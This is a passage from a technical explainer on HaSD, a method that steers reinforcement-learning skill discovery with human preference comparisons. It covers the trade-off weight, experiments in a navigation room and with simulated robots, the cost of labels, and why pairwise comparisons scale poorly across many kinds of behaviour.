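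Suppose, for illustration, that a shortcut through a hazard has a diversity reward of 1.0 and an alignment reward of −1, while a detour has 0.7 and +1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortcut earns $1.0 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and the detour earns $0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8$, so the agent learns to cross the hazard. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the shortcut earns 0.8 and the detour 0.9, so the agent learns to go round. The two routes earn the same reward at $\alpha = 0.15$. The reward model penalizes the hazard equally in both cases, but at the lower setting alignment has too little weight to offset the shortcut's higher diversity reward.

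Hussonnois and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ in all their experiments with HaSD. The same value could be strict with one reward model and lenient with another, because its effect depends on the scale of $\hat r$, which comparisons don't determine well. If a simulated labeller always picks the segment with the larger hidden sum, and the reward model already ranks all the pairs correctly, then doubling every predicted reward makes the observed answers even more probable. Training therefore tends to inflate the rewards until some other part of the set-up limits them.

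Comparisons are of little use at the start of training, when the agent has seen little of the environment and does nothing coherent. HaSD therefore starts without feedback, setting $\alpha$ to zero so that the policy trains on the diversity reward alone. This phase lasted 30,000 of 1 million time steps in the simplest environment, and 150,000 of 5 or 10 million with the simulated robots. PEBBLE also lets its agent explore before the first query, but HaSD needs no separate exploration method because skill discovery already makes the agent explore.

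After that, the program collects comparisons in rounds, as CDP does, and picks the pairs of segments at random from the agent's stored experience.

### A room with four hazards

The main test took place in Nav2D, the round room where CDP's skills had taken unsafe routes. At each step, the simulated labeller's hidden reward was the agent's distance from its starting point, plus the length of its latest step, minus 1 if it was in a hazard. The first two terms reward travelling, which LSD already rewards. The labeller's preferences therefore conflicted with the diversity objective only over the hazards, which makes this a fairly easy test for a method that adds the two together.

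DIAYN and LSD served as baselines without preferences, and CDP as a baseline with them. The fourth baseline was SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning), which *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced for agents that have to cope with changes to their environment. SMERL tries to teach an agent several ways to do a task so that it can still succeed if one stops working, just as someone who knows several paths through a forest can still get through when the shortest one is blocked.

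SMERL starts from a task reward $r$. An ordinary agent first trains on the task, and the best total it achieves becomes the benchmark $R^*$. A policy with skill codes then trains on

$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r(s,a) + w\, \mathbb{1}[R \ge R^* - \varepsilon]\, \tilde r(s)$$

where $\tilde r$ is DIAYN's diversity reward and $w$ is a fixed weight. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the benchmark is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 10, a skill with a total of 92 earns extra for being different from the others, while a skill with a total of 85 earns only the task reward. HaSD rewards diversity from the beginning and adds preferences later, whereas SMERL demands good performance first.

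Hussonnois and colleagues ran two versions of SMERL. One received the labeller's hidden reward directly, an advantage that no method would have with a real person. The other, SMERL+PbRL, had to learn the reward from comparisons, as HaSD does.

They drew 2,000 skills from policies trained with five random seeds. They measured coverage in cells 0.1 units wide and alignment as the rescaled average hidden reward. LSD's skills covered the whole room, including the hazards. HaSD's skills avoided the hazards and still covered the safe parts well. Both versions of SMERL had slightly better alignment than HaSD but much lower coverage, probably because a skill that strays from the best-scoring behaviour loses its diversity reward. DIAYN and CDP did worse than all of these on the two measures together.

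Hussonnois and colleagues prefer HaSD to SMERL because it gave up only a little alignment for a lot of coverage. The coverage figures may slightly understate how well HaSD did compared with LSD, since they give LSD credit for cells inside the hazards.

### Reusing the skills

Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a second controller to reach goals in the same room by choosing codes. The start and goal were random safe places, and the controller received a reward only on arrival and no information about the hazards. The skills came from a modified training run with random starting positions, so that they would work from anywhere in the room.

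The table gives the averages over nine seeds, with 1,000 goals. The cost measures how much the agent entered hazards on the way.

| Method | Source of preferences | Goals reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | None | 99.5% | 12.01 |
| HaSD | Comparisons | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL | Hidden reward | 75.6% | 9.49 |
| SMERL+PbRL | Comparisons | 68.9% | 3.86 |
| DIAYN | None | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD reached almost as many goals as LSD with a little over half the hazard cost. The controller wasn't trained to avoid hazards, so the reduction must come from the skills. The controller chose a new code at every time step and could have steered the agent almost anywhere, so the policy seems to have learned to veer away from hazards under most codes.

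Hussonnois and colleagues ranked the methods on each measure and added the ranks. HaSD came first, only one point ahead of LSD and SMERL+PbRL. A user who could not tolerate hazards would reasonably choose SMERL+PbRL, which had the lowest cost but missed nearly a third of the goals. Oddly, SMERL had more than twice the cost when it received the true reward as when it learned one from comparisons, so something other than knowledge of the preferences must be affecting these figures.

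### Choosing the trade-off after training

Choosing $\alpha$ raises the same problem as choosing CDP's threshold, because trying another value means a new training run with new comparisons. One run with the more complex robots took 72 hours, so trying five values one after another would take 15 days.

Hussonnois argued in 2023 that an agent needs ways to observe and adjust its own diversity. The variant α-HaSD makes that diversity adjustable. The policy takes $\alpha$ as another input and becomes $\pi(a|s,z,\alpha)$. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a code $z$ and picks $\alpha$ at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The policy then trains on the HaSD reward with that $\alpha$.

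All five settings can share one reward model, because $\alpha$ changes only how much the labeller's preferences count. After training, the user can try different values, watch the resulting skills and pick a setting without answering another query.

In Nav2D, the skills at $\alpha = 0$ looked like LSD's and ignored the hazards. As $\alpha$ rose, the skills covered less of the room and matched the preferences better. Hussonnois and colleagues plotted these skill sets with those of the other methods and marked the Pareto front, the sets that no other set beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The α-HaSD sets lay on the front or close to it. Learning several trade-offs in one network therefore did not seem to make any of them much worse.

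The policy also worked with values between those it had trained on, such as 0.4, but it failed with values outside that range. Someone who finds the skills at $\alpha = 1$ still too risky can't make them safer by entering 2, because 1 was the largest value used in training. Whoever trains the policy must therefore guess how much caution future users might want.

Hussonnois and colleagues found that a negative $\alpha$ can lead HaSD to discover skills that go against the labeller's preferences, since the sum then rewards whatever the labeller dislikes. They recommend keeping $\alpha$ positive.

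They also present α-HaSD as a way to serve users with different preferences, but it only lets people who agree on where the hazards are choose different levels of caution. If two people disagree about what counts as a hazard, no value of $\alpha$ will satisfy both, and they would need separate reward models trained on separate comparisons.

### Preferences that work against variety

In two further experiments, Hussonnois and colleagues chose preferences that conflict more sharply with the diversity objective. In the first, the simulated labeller preferred paths that went far into the north-east of the room. LSD rewards skills for going in all directions, so any skill whose code points south-west loses most of its diversity reward if it follows the labeller's preference. The resulting skills covered only the north-east.

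In the second, the labeller preferred L-shaped paths, and the agent learned paths of roughly that shape. LSD's objective doesn't encourage this kind of movement, so it came from the comparisons. Unlike a preference about places, a preference about the shape of a path can't be learned from the agent's current coordinates alone, because they don't show whether it has just turned a corner. The agent normally observes only those coordinates in Nav2D, so Hussonnois and colleagues had to give the agent and the reward model the last three positions. With real users, somebody would have to anticipate that a preference depends on the recent past and include enough past positions in the observations.

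The evidence for both results is pictures of the paths, without measurements. Each experiment also tested only one preference, such as going north-east, that all the skills could satisfy at once. Hussonnois and colleagues extended HaSD in 2026 to handle several preferred kinds of behaviour together, but it covered them noticeably less well once there were four.

### Five robots

Hussonnois and colleagues tested HaSD on simulated robots because a robot has to learn to move, whereas an agent in Nav2D moves exactly as it chooses. They used five robots from Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of environments for research on safe reinforcement learning. In order of increasing complexity, these were Point, Car, Racecar, Doggo and Ant.

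In the first environment, Hazard-Room, each robot started in the middle of a square room with four hazards and had 200 time steps. It could drive or walk through the outer walls, but the labeller disliked this. The hidden reward was the robot's distance from the start, minus 100 for each step in a hazard and minus 10 for passing through a wall. In the second, Push-Room, the robot started in a corner and had 400 steps. The labeller preferred behaviour that moved a box as far as possible from the centre, and coverage was the number of cells the box visited.

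| Robot | LSD in Hazard-Room | HaSD in Hazard-Room | Box coverage in Push-Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | High coverage, low alignment | Better balance of the two | Higher with HaSD |
| Car | Low coverage, little cost | Relied mostly on the alignment reward | Higher with HaSD |
| Racecar | High coverage, low alignment | Better balance of the two | Higher with HaSD |
| Doggo | Low coverage, little cost | Relied mostly on the alignment reward | Higher with HaSD |
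| Ant | Low coverage, little cost | Relied mostly on the alignment reward | Higher with HaSD |

With the Point and Racecar robots, the Hazard-Room results resembled those in Nav2D, and α-HaSD again produced a useful range of trade-offs. To save work, Hussonnois and colleagues tried SMERL+PbRL only with Point, where it again had high alignment and very low coverage. They expected the same result with the other robots.

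LSD failed to learn relevant skills with Car, Doggo and Ant. Its skills incurred little cost, but only because the robots hardly moved and so didn't run into anything. The robots' complexity can't fully explain the failure, since Car is supposed to be simpler to control than Racecar, where LSD worked. LSD already had trouble in this environment with the robots' lidar, a sensor that detects where the hazards are. When the function $\phi$ received the lidar readings, the skills became static and similar to one another. LSD measures distance between lists of numbers, so a change in the readings can probably count as travel. Hussonnois and colleagues removed the readings from $\phi$'s input, which helped but meant that a person again had to select features by hand.

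HaSD inherits this weakness, because only the diversity term in its reward depends on the code $z$; the alignment term is the same for every skill. If $\phi$ gives the skills nothing to pursue, a behaviour earns the same reward under every code, so the skills have no incentive to differ. What remains is ordinary learning from preferences. A robot can still learn to travel and avoid hazards, because the labeller prefers that, but the hidden reward doesn't favour different destinations for different skills. The Hazard-Room results for these three robots are therefore weak evidence that HaSD can align a varied set of skills, since LSD supplied so little variety to align.

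Other experiments suggest that LSD is a poor base for harder environments. In Yang and colleagues' camera-image tasks, LSD failed to learn skills that moved the agent around, while METRA succeeded. Hussonnois and colleagues point out that HaSD doesn't depend on a particular skill discovery method, so METRA's version of $\phi$ could replace LSD's, though their experiments used only LSD.

The Push-Room results support HaSD more strongly. LSD's reward doesn't single out the box, so a robot can get a high reward by moving only itself. Preference comparisons steer the robot toward the box without specifying where the box should go, so the diversity reward can still lead the robot to push it in different directions. With all five robots, HaSD moved the box over more of the room than LSD did. But LSD received no preferences, so the comparison mainly shows that preferences help. It doesn't show whether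 HaSD uses them better than CDP or SMERL+PbRL would have.

### Adding or multiplying

Some later methods multiply the diversity reward by a measure of desirability where HaSD adds a separate reward. Yang and colleagues multiply METRA's reward by a score between 0 and 1 that comes from a large pretrained model. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, class HaSD with the methods that add a weighted guidance term, and instead use

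$$r = w(s)\,(\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z$$

where the weight $w(s)$ is larger in states that people consider desirable.

In a sum, a large enough diversity reward can always outweigh the labeller's dislike. Multiplication makes this harder. If the score is 0 on the shortcut in the earlier example and 1 on the detour, the shortcut gets a reward of 0 and the detour gets 0.7, without anyone having to tune $\alpha$ first.

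Adding the rewards has an advantage over multiplying them when skill discovery itself fails. A robot that hasn't learned to move has a diversity reward close to zero, and multiplying this by any reasonable score still gives almost nothing, so the guidance can't teach the robot to move. HaSD adds an alignment reward that doesn't depend on the diversity reward, so it can still teach a robot such as Car, Doggo or Ant to move.

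## How many comparisons are needed and what each costs

The labels limit how closely HaSD's skills can match what the labeller wants, and a person has to watch two recordings to produce each label.

### HaSD's feedback budget

Hussonnois and colleagues collected comparisons in ten sessions per training run, with 128 queries per session in Nav2D and 280 with the simulated robots.

| | Nav2D | Point, Car and Racecar | Doggo and Ant |
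|---|---|---|---|
| Total comparisons | 1,280 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| First session at step | 30,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Steps between sessions | 12,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Last session at step | 138,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Length of the run in steps | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |

These figures come from the paper's list of settings. Hussonnois and colleagues write that they did not limit the feedback budget unless they say otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed number of sessions. If some runs used more than ten sessions, the true totals are higher.

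When the Nav2D experiment was repeated with fewer labels, HaSD's alignment fell as the number of labels decreased. With 40 labels, it performed about as well as LSD, which uses none.

A rough calculation suggests why 40 labels achieve so little. HaSD pairs segments at random, and the reward model can learn about hazards only from pairs in which at least one segment enters a hazard. If a quarter of all segments do, about 44% of pairs will include one. That makes 17 or 18 of the 40 comparisons useful, or about four for each of the room's hazards.

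Having fewer labels hurt SMERL+PbRL more than HaSD. An inaccurate reward model also causes SMERL to give its diversity bonus to the wrong skills. HaSD is more robust partly because its diversity reward needs no labels.

For α-HaSD, Hussonnois and colleagues measured the effect of the label budget using the hypervolume, which is the area that a group of skill sets dominates on a plot of coverage against alignment. A skill set with coverage 0.8 and alignment 0.5 dominates a rectangle of area 0.4. Adding a second set with coverage 0.5 and alignment 0.9 extends the area to 0.6. The hypervolume shrank as the label budget decreased, but changing $\alpha$ produced a range of alignment values even with very few labels.

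These tests used only Nav2D. A reward model for a legged robot has many more inputs than Nav2D's two coordinates, so guidance probably needs more labels to work for such a robot.

### When the labels arrive

Under the listed schedule, the labeller in Nav2D answers the last query at step 138,000 of 1 million, after about 1,840 episodes. The policy trains for the remaining 862,000 steps on a reward model that receives no new labels. In Doggo and Ant, labelling ends after 6% of the run.

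Skills that appear later get their alignment reward from a model trained without labels for anything like them. Suppose Doggo stumbles about for the first 600,000 steps and learns to gallop at step 2 million. The labeller has compared many kinds of stumbling but no galloping. What the model has learned about hazards may still apply, because a hazard is bad however the robot enters it. But if the labeller would have disliked the gallop itself, the model can't reflect that.

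Hussonnois and colleagues argue that preferences evolve as the agent discovers more varied behaviour, which lets the agent learn increasingly complex aligned skills. Their schedule leaves little time for this process.

Christiano and colleagues spread their labels over more of the training. In the simulated robot tasks, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy, then requested labels at a rate that fell gradually, to half its initial value after 2 million time steps. When they instead collected all the labels at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endlessly repeating volleys.

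HaSD's schedule is less extreme, because it has ten sessions and the agent has already explored before the first one. Its good results in Nav2D suggest that early labels are enough for a small room with fixed hazards. Spreading the same ten sessions over the whole run would require no more labels, but the policy would train for longer on a less accurate reward model. The labeller would also have to stay available throughout the run, which took 24 hours with the simpler robots and 72 with Doggo and Ant.

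### A test with human labels

Hussonnois and colleagues ran one experiment with real human feedback, in Nav2D. They answered 1,400 queries themselves in one hour, or about 2.6 seconds per query. They used still images instead of videos because they found this faster. Each image showed the path the agent had followed during one segment.

Before the new runs began, people compared segments from earlier runs of α-HaSD, and the researchers trained a reward model on their answers. During the new runs, this model answered the comparison queries in place of a person, and α-HaSD learned a second reward model from those answers in the usual way. The resulting skills had a hypervolume similar to that of skills trained with the hidden reward. Hussonnois and colleagues describe the procedure as noisier than asking people directly, since errors in the first model can carry over to the second.

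The experiment shows that 1,400 human answers can contain enough information to guide skill discovery in this room. It is weaker evidence about how many labels an ordinary user would need, because the labellers knew the task well and judged segments from agents that had already learned a variety of skills. Someone training a new robot has no such recordings and must start with whatever the robot does first.

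The 2.6-second time also depends on Nav2D's simplicity. A line on a map shows everything that matters about a moving point, but it would not show whether a cheetah had run or rolled along it, so judging most robots requires video.

One advantage of the procedure, which the paper doesn't emphasise, is that the first model can be reused to answer any number of queries in any number of training runs, so the hour of human work doesn't have to be repeated for each run.

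### Label counts for single tasks

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of their simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each Atari video game. They also taught the simulated robots new behaviours that had no reward function. A backflip took 900 comparisons, and teaching the HalfCheetah robot to move forward on one leg took 800. People took three to five seconds on an average comparison, so each experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of human work.

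More recent comparison counts for single tasks are of the same order of magnitude. SkiP needed 300 to 1,000 comparisons for most of its kitchen tasks. *PAWS* (2026) describes a test with 500 comparisons for each of two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. Ten people who were not authors each compared 50 pairs of videos per task.

HaSD used 2,800 comparisons, four times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for a simulated robot and about half as many as they used for an Atari game. That is reasonable because one set of labels guides every skill the robot learns, although each set covered only one preference.

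The comparison also favours HaSD because its 2,800 labels came from a simulated labeller that made no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues found that, on most of the simulated robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. At half the efficiency, HaSD would need 5,600 human labels. This estimate is rough because the results with human labels came from a single run per task, and on the Ant task human labels worked better than synthetic ones.

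### The price of a comparison

The cost of the labels for one training run is

$$C = N \times \frac{t_{\text{view}} + t_{\text{decide}}}{3600} \times w$$

where $N$ is the number of labels, $t_{\text{view}}$ and $t_{\text{decide}}$ are the seconds a person spends watching and deciding for each one, and $w$ is the hourly wage. At 2.6 seconds per label, the speed with still images, 2,800 labels take 7,280 seconds, or two hours. With videos, a pair might take 12 seconds, for example if two four-second clips play one after the other and the person needs four more seconds to choose. The same 2,800 labels then take 9.3 hours. At 15 euros an hour, the two totals come to about 30 and 140 euros.

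These are small sums for a research project. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would take five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns, because labelling cost little more than computing. This may still hold for a single run of HaSD if labelling is as fast as it was for them.

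Measurements from other robot studies suggest that answering a comparison often isn't quick. In *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), five people compared videos of a simulated four-legged robot walking. They saw two candidate videos alongside a reference video of the desired behaviour, and either chose the candidate closer to the reference or said they couldn't decide. A response took about seven seconds on average, even though participants had to consider only the height and tilt of the robot's body.

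de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, asked 31 people to compare routes that a wheeled robot took past a standing person. Each participant answered 75 queries, split evenly between a virtual-reality headset and two kinds of video. The two routes played one after the other, and participants could not choose until both had finished. A session lasted about an hour and paid 15 euros, which works out at 48 seconds and 20 cents per comparison. The hour included questionnaires, so 48 seconds is an upper limit on the time per answer, but whoever pays for the labels also pays for the rest of the session.

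In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), participants explored behaviours that a robot could use as signals. They averaged 27 seconds per query with a query-based interface.

| Study | What people judged | Seconds per label | Hours for 2,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussonnois and colleagues | Still images of paths | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Christiano and colleagues | Clips of one to two seconds | 3 to 5 | 2.3 to 3.9 |
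| Kadokawa and colleagues | Videos of a walking robot | About 7 | 5.4 |
| *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* | Robot signals | 27 | 21 |
| de Heuvel and colleagues | Complete routes, one after the other | At most 48 | At most 37 |

The times differ by more than a factor of ten, so the number of labels alone is a poor measure of human effort. Much of the difference comes from the length of the recordings. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and that beyond this minimum the time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun.

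An experiment with real robot arms lets us estimate how much of the time for a comparison goes into watching the videos. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, had people judge each pair of videos on several criteria, such as speed and smoothness, instead of giving one overall verdict. This was about 1.85 times faster per label, because people watched the videos once and then gave several answers. If they judged five criteria per pair, as in two of the four tasks, and every decision took equally long, watching took up about 57% of the time for an ordinary comparison. Making the decision easier could therefore save less than half the time.

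Some comparisons take time but produce no preference. When the two walking robots in Kadokawa and colleagues' study were about equally close to the desired behaviour, participants said they couldn't decide in around 60% of cases. If a training program discards these answers, as theirs does when it updates the reward model, only about 40% of such queries yield a usable label, and the time per usable label rises from 7 seconds to about 17.5. This is the worst case, since people could always decide when the difference was large enough. A program that treats these answers as ties still learns something from them.

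The formula also leaves out the time the labeller spends waiting between sessions. If a 5-million-step HaSD run takes 24 hours at a steady speed, the 50,000 steps between two sessions take about 14 minutes. At 12 seconds per label, a session of 280 queries takes 56 minutes, and the whole process, including waiting, would take about 11.5 hours. At 2.6 seconds per label, the labeller would spend slightly longer waiting than working.

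In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods for keeping people in such a loop. In their method, the user spends a few minutes driving a car in a learned simulator, sometimes properly and sometimes with deliberate mistakes. The program then cuts pairs of segments from these recordings, so the user can answer all the questions without waiting for an agent to train. This works for a car that a person can steer with the arrow keys, but in skill discovery the behaviours that most need judging are often ones that nobody would have thought to demonstrate, such as a cheetah that travels by rolling.

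### Repeated runs

A user who needs one set of skills and gets the settings right the first time only needs to label comparisons for one run. Tuning $\alpha$ by trying five values in separate runs would require 14,000 comparisons, or 47 hours at 12 seconds each. α-HaSD would save about 37 of those hours, but tuning other settings, such as segment length, would still require separate runs.

Researchers also have to repeat each run with different random seeds, because reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs. Hussonnois and colleagues tested HaSD on five robots in two environments with five seeds each, for a total of 50 runs. At 2,800 comparisons per run, people would have had to answer 140,000 queries. At 12 seconds each, this would take 467 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks of 40 hours, not counting labels for α-HaSD or a rival method.

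Studies that do use human labels keep the numbers small. One experiment in *CLARIFY* (2025), a paper on ambiguous comparisons, used 100 labels per run and three runs per method, or 300 labels per method. Torne and colleagues wanted to give a baseline that uses one overall verdict per pair as many labels as their own method had. For a task where a robot folds shorts, their method had used 239 pairs of videos and ten criteria, so an exact match could have taken up to 2,390 separate comparisons. They judged this prohibitive and stopped at 1,336. HaSD's budget for a single run is larger than 2,390.

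Kadokawa and colleagues also considered it impractical for people to label every query in a full comparison of methods. They used their human participants to calibrate a simulated labeller, which then answered the queries in the main experiments. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on human preferences in robotics uses a hidden reward function instead of people because of the cost. This expense is also why nobody knows precisely how many human labels guided skill discovery needs.

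## Why pairwise comparisons scale poorly to many skills

A few thousand comparisons are feasible when one preference covers all the skills. But people often want several kinds of behaviour from a robot, such as running, jumping and kicking a ball, and Hussonnois and colleagues argued in April 2026 that preference feedback becomes less efficient as the number of kinds grows. Six separate problems could cause this, and they are easy to confuse because each one increases the number of labels needed. Only some are specific to comparisons, so switching to another kind of human label would not remove the rest.

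### One answer carries little information

A comparison has two possible answers, so it can carry at most one bit, which is the amount of information needed to settle a question with two equally likely outcomes. It carries less if the labeller sometimes picks the worse segment. Suppose that either segment is equally likely to be the better one, and that the labeller picks the better one with probability $p$. Before the answer, the uncertainty is one bit. Afterwards, the chosen segment is the better one with probability $p$, and some uncertainty remains. The information gained is the difference:

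$$I = 1 - \big(-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big)$$

In the earlier example, where the rewards summed to 3 and 2, $p$ was 0.73. The remaining uncertainty is $0.73 \times 0.454 + 0.27 \times 1.889 = 0.84$ bits, so the answer gives about 0.16 bits of information. Even a majority vote of seven people answering independently would pick the better segment only about 91% of the time.

Ranking 100 segments from worst to best means identifying one of $100!$ possible orders, which takes $\log_2(100!)$, or about 525 bits. That requires at least 525 comparisons if every label is correct, or about 3,300 if each provides only 0.16 bits.

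Other kinds of answer can carry more information. A rating from 1 to 10, one of six types of feedback studied in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), can carry up to $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. A person who can't reliably tell a 6 from a 7 provides less, but Kaufmann and colleagues also note that comparisons convey relatively little information per label.

0.16 bits slightly underestimates the information in a comparison, because it counts only information about which segment is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people choose a segment also shows how much better it is. If they choose it 73% of the time, the sums differ by 1, and if 95% of the time, by about 3.

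Each comparison provides little information, so even a single task needs many labels. Adding skills increases the amount to be learned but doesn't reduce the information per comparison, so this can be only part of the reason comparisons scale poorly.

### Random pairs rarely show the contrast that matters

HaSD's random pairing makes useful comparisons scarce when the behaviour that matters is rare. The earlier calculation for 40 labels assumed that a quarter of all segments enter a hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that only 5% do. A pair contrasts hazard with safety if exactly one of its segments touches a hazard, which happens with probability

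$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

About 4 out of 40 comparisons would show the contrast, or about 122 out of 1,280. Most of the other answers would only be about how far the agent travelled.

Wanted behaviour can be rarer than this. When Hussonnois and colleagues (2026) drew segments at random, only 15% of the labels for a four-legged robot and 2% for a one-legged hopper went to any of the behaviours they were looking for. At 2%, about 55 of 1,400 random pairs (4%) would contain exactly one wanted segment. If four wanted behaviours were equally common, each would appear in only about 14 of those pairs.

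Hussonnois and colleagues also offer a proof that comparisons scale worse than labels that name the kind of behaviour in a single segment. Let $K$ be the number of kinds, counting everything irrelevant as one kind, and let $p$ now be the share of irrelevant segments. If the relevant kinds are equally common, each makes up a share

$$q = \frac{1-p}{K-1}$$

of all segments. The proof has the program choose one relevant kind in advance and counts a comparison as informative if the first segment is of that kind and the second is not. The probability of this is $q(1-q)$, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/K$. It counts a label as informative if the segment belongs to any relevant kind, and the probability of that is $1-p$, however many kinds there are.

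These two counts measure different things. The table applies each count to both kinds of feedback, assuming for illustration that half of all segments are irrelevant.

| Query | What counts as informative | 4 relevant kinds | 16 relevant kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, as in the proof | The first segment is of the chosen kind and the second is not | 10.9% | 3.0% |
| Comparison, either order | Exactly one segment is of the chosen kind | 21.9% | 6.1% |
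| Label, as in the proof | The segment is of any relevant kind | 50% | 50% |
| Label, one chosen kind | The segment is of the chosen kind | 12.5% | 3.1% |

As the number of kinds grows, the chance that a label is informative about any one kind falls just as fast as the chance that a comparison is. The chance is also lower for a label, because a comparison shows two segments instead of one. The proposition is correct as stated, but it mostly reflects having to spread a fixed number of labels over more kinds.

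Asking labellers to name what is in a segment still has an advantage, because their answer is useful whichever relevant kind of behaviour appears. If they must instead be told which kind to judge before seeing a pair, many questions will be about a kind that neither segment contains.

Instead of sampling pairs at random, a program could look for rare behaviour before asking for any comparisons, but it is hard to know which pairs are worth asking about.

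### Pairs that people can't tell apart

Many programs select pairs whose outcome the reward model predicts with little confidence. These often include two segments of nearly equal quality, since a small change in the predicted rewards can reverse the predicted answer. People find such pairs hard to judge too. *S-EPOA* (2024) calls this problem the indistinguishability of segments and proposes a remedy. In its human experiment, people watched pairs of videos with various differences in total reward and chose the segment that better followed an instruction, such as to run as fast as possible. Their answers confirmed that similar segments are hard to judge in practice. If a labeller picks the better of two similar segments 55% of the time, the answer carries only 0.007 bits of information, less than a twentieth of what it would carry if the labeller were right 73% of the time.

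Volume removal, a rule for selecting questions, chooses the one expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. According to *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), comparing a trajectory with itself is among the best possible questions under this rule, even though the answer reveals nothing about the person's preferences. Letting people answer "About Equal" removes this flaw. A rule based on information gain did better still, learning faster on all four tasks and leading to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

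In June 2026 Luan and colleagues argued that indistinguishable pairs are a worse problem for skill discovery, where labels are few and potential tasks are many. They had people rate single segments instead of comparing pairs. The argument about scarce labels is sound, because losing ten answers matters more out of 40 than out of 1,000. But they did not test their method with comparisons, so their experiments don't show how serious the problem is.

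Skill discovery may even produce fewer pairs that look alike. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that two trajectories from the same policy become more similar as the policy settles on one behaviour, so they recommend pairing a trajectory from the latest policy with one from an older policy. A policy with many skills doesn't settle on one behaviour, and HaSD's random pairs already mix old and new experience.

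However, two segments can look quite different and still be impossible to rank. If one robot runs north and another runs south, a labeller who cares only about hazards has no reason to prefer either. A method that rewards variety will produce many such pairs.

### One label covers many time steps

Each answer applies to whole segments, so the reward model has to infer which states were responsible. Suppose a 25-step segment loses because the agent touched a hazard for one step. A reward of −2.5 for that step and a reward of −0.1 for every step explain the answer equally well, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only each segment's total reward. High rewards in the winning segment could also explain it. To tell these explanations apart, the model needs other comparisons in which the same safe states appear without the hazard.

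Wu and Sun ran into this problem in their mathematical analysis. They could not guarantee that a reward learned from preferences would be accurate for each state and action, so they worked with differences between whole trajectories. That may be good enough for a single task, where the policy only has to earn a high total reward. It is riskier when skills combine familiar states in new ways. Suppose that every labelled segment that entered a hazard first passed through the same doorway. The reward model may assign part of the penalty to the doorway, and then discourage a skill that goes through it and turns safely away.

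Shorter segments make it easier to assign credit, but each comparison then covers less behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes this trade-off and reports tests with simulated labels for segments of 1 to 20 steps. When labels were error-free, those based on regret led to better learned rewards than those based on summed reward for segments of up to six steps. At 20 steps, the results were similar. Whether people judge segments by regret or summed reward may therefore matter less at HaSD's longer segment lengths, although the tests did not include segments that long.

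Rating single segments doesn't solve the credit assignment problem. Luan and colleagues assume that all states in a segment deserve the same label, so a safe state just before a hazard is labeled bad. This is cruder than using a reward model, but it avoids the extra uncertainty about which of two segments decided the answer.

### Skills change after people have labelled them

In the 2025 paper on HaSD, Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that alignment quality depends heavily on the number of labels. They consider this limitation common in learning from people but worse in skill discovery, because training takes a long time and the space of possible behaviours is large.

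Even behaviour that appears before the last labelling session may get few labels. Suppose a new behaviour appears at step 100,000 in Nav2D and takes up a tenth of the agent's experience from then on. If the program stores everything, the behaviour makes up only 2.8% of the stored experience at the last session, at step 138,000. About 7 of that session's 128 random pairs would compare it with something else. Including the three previous sessions, the total is about 16 of the 1,280 comparisons in the whole run.

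Wu and Sun's pairing rule would help here. If one segment in every pair came from the current policy and the other from before the behaviour appeared, about 13 of the 128 pairs in the last session would show the behaviour in one segment and not the other. But the rule can't help with behaviour that appears after labelling stops.

The same timing problem affects ratings and category labels. Comparisons may have an advantage, because ratings depend on what the labeller is used to. A clumsy walk might get 8 out of 10 when most robots are falling over and 4 out of 10 once they can run, even though the labeller's preferences haven't changed. A comparison that ranked the walk above a fall would still be valid.

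### One score for several kinds of behaviour

The most fundamental objection is that HaSD's reward model scores every behaviour on one scale, so it has to rank running against jumping even if the labeller wants both. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that preference-based methods therefore tend to produce skills that are aligned but too similar in kind, such as many ways of running forward and no jumping. They cite earlier statistical work by Zhao and others for the claim that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify several kinds of behaviour.

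A small example shows why. Imagine a labeller who wants a robot to learn both running and jumping. Half the time she has running in mind, and half the time jumping. When she thinks of running, she prefers running to anything else and chooses at random between jumping and sitting. When she thinks of jumping, she prefers jumping and chooses at random between running and sitting. Over many comparisons, her answers would be as follows:

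- She chooses running over jumping 50% of the time.
- She chooses running over sitting 75% of the time.
- She chooses jumping over sitting 75% of the time.

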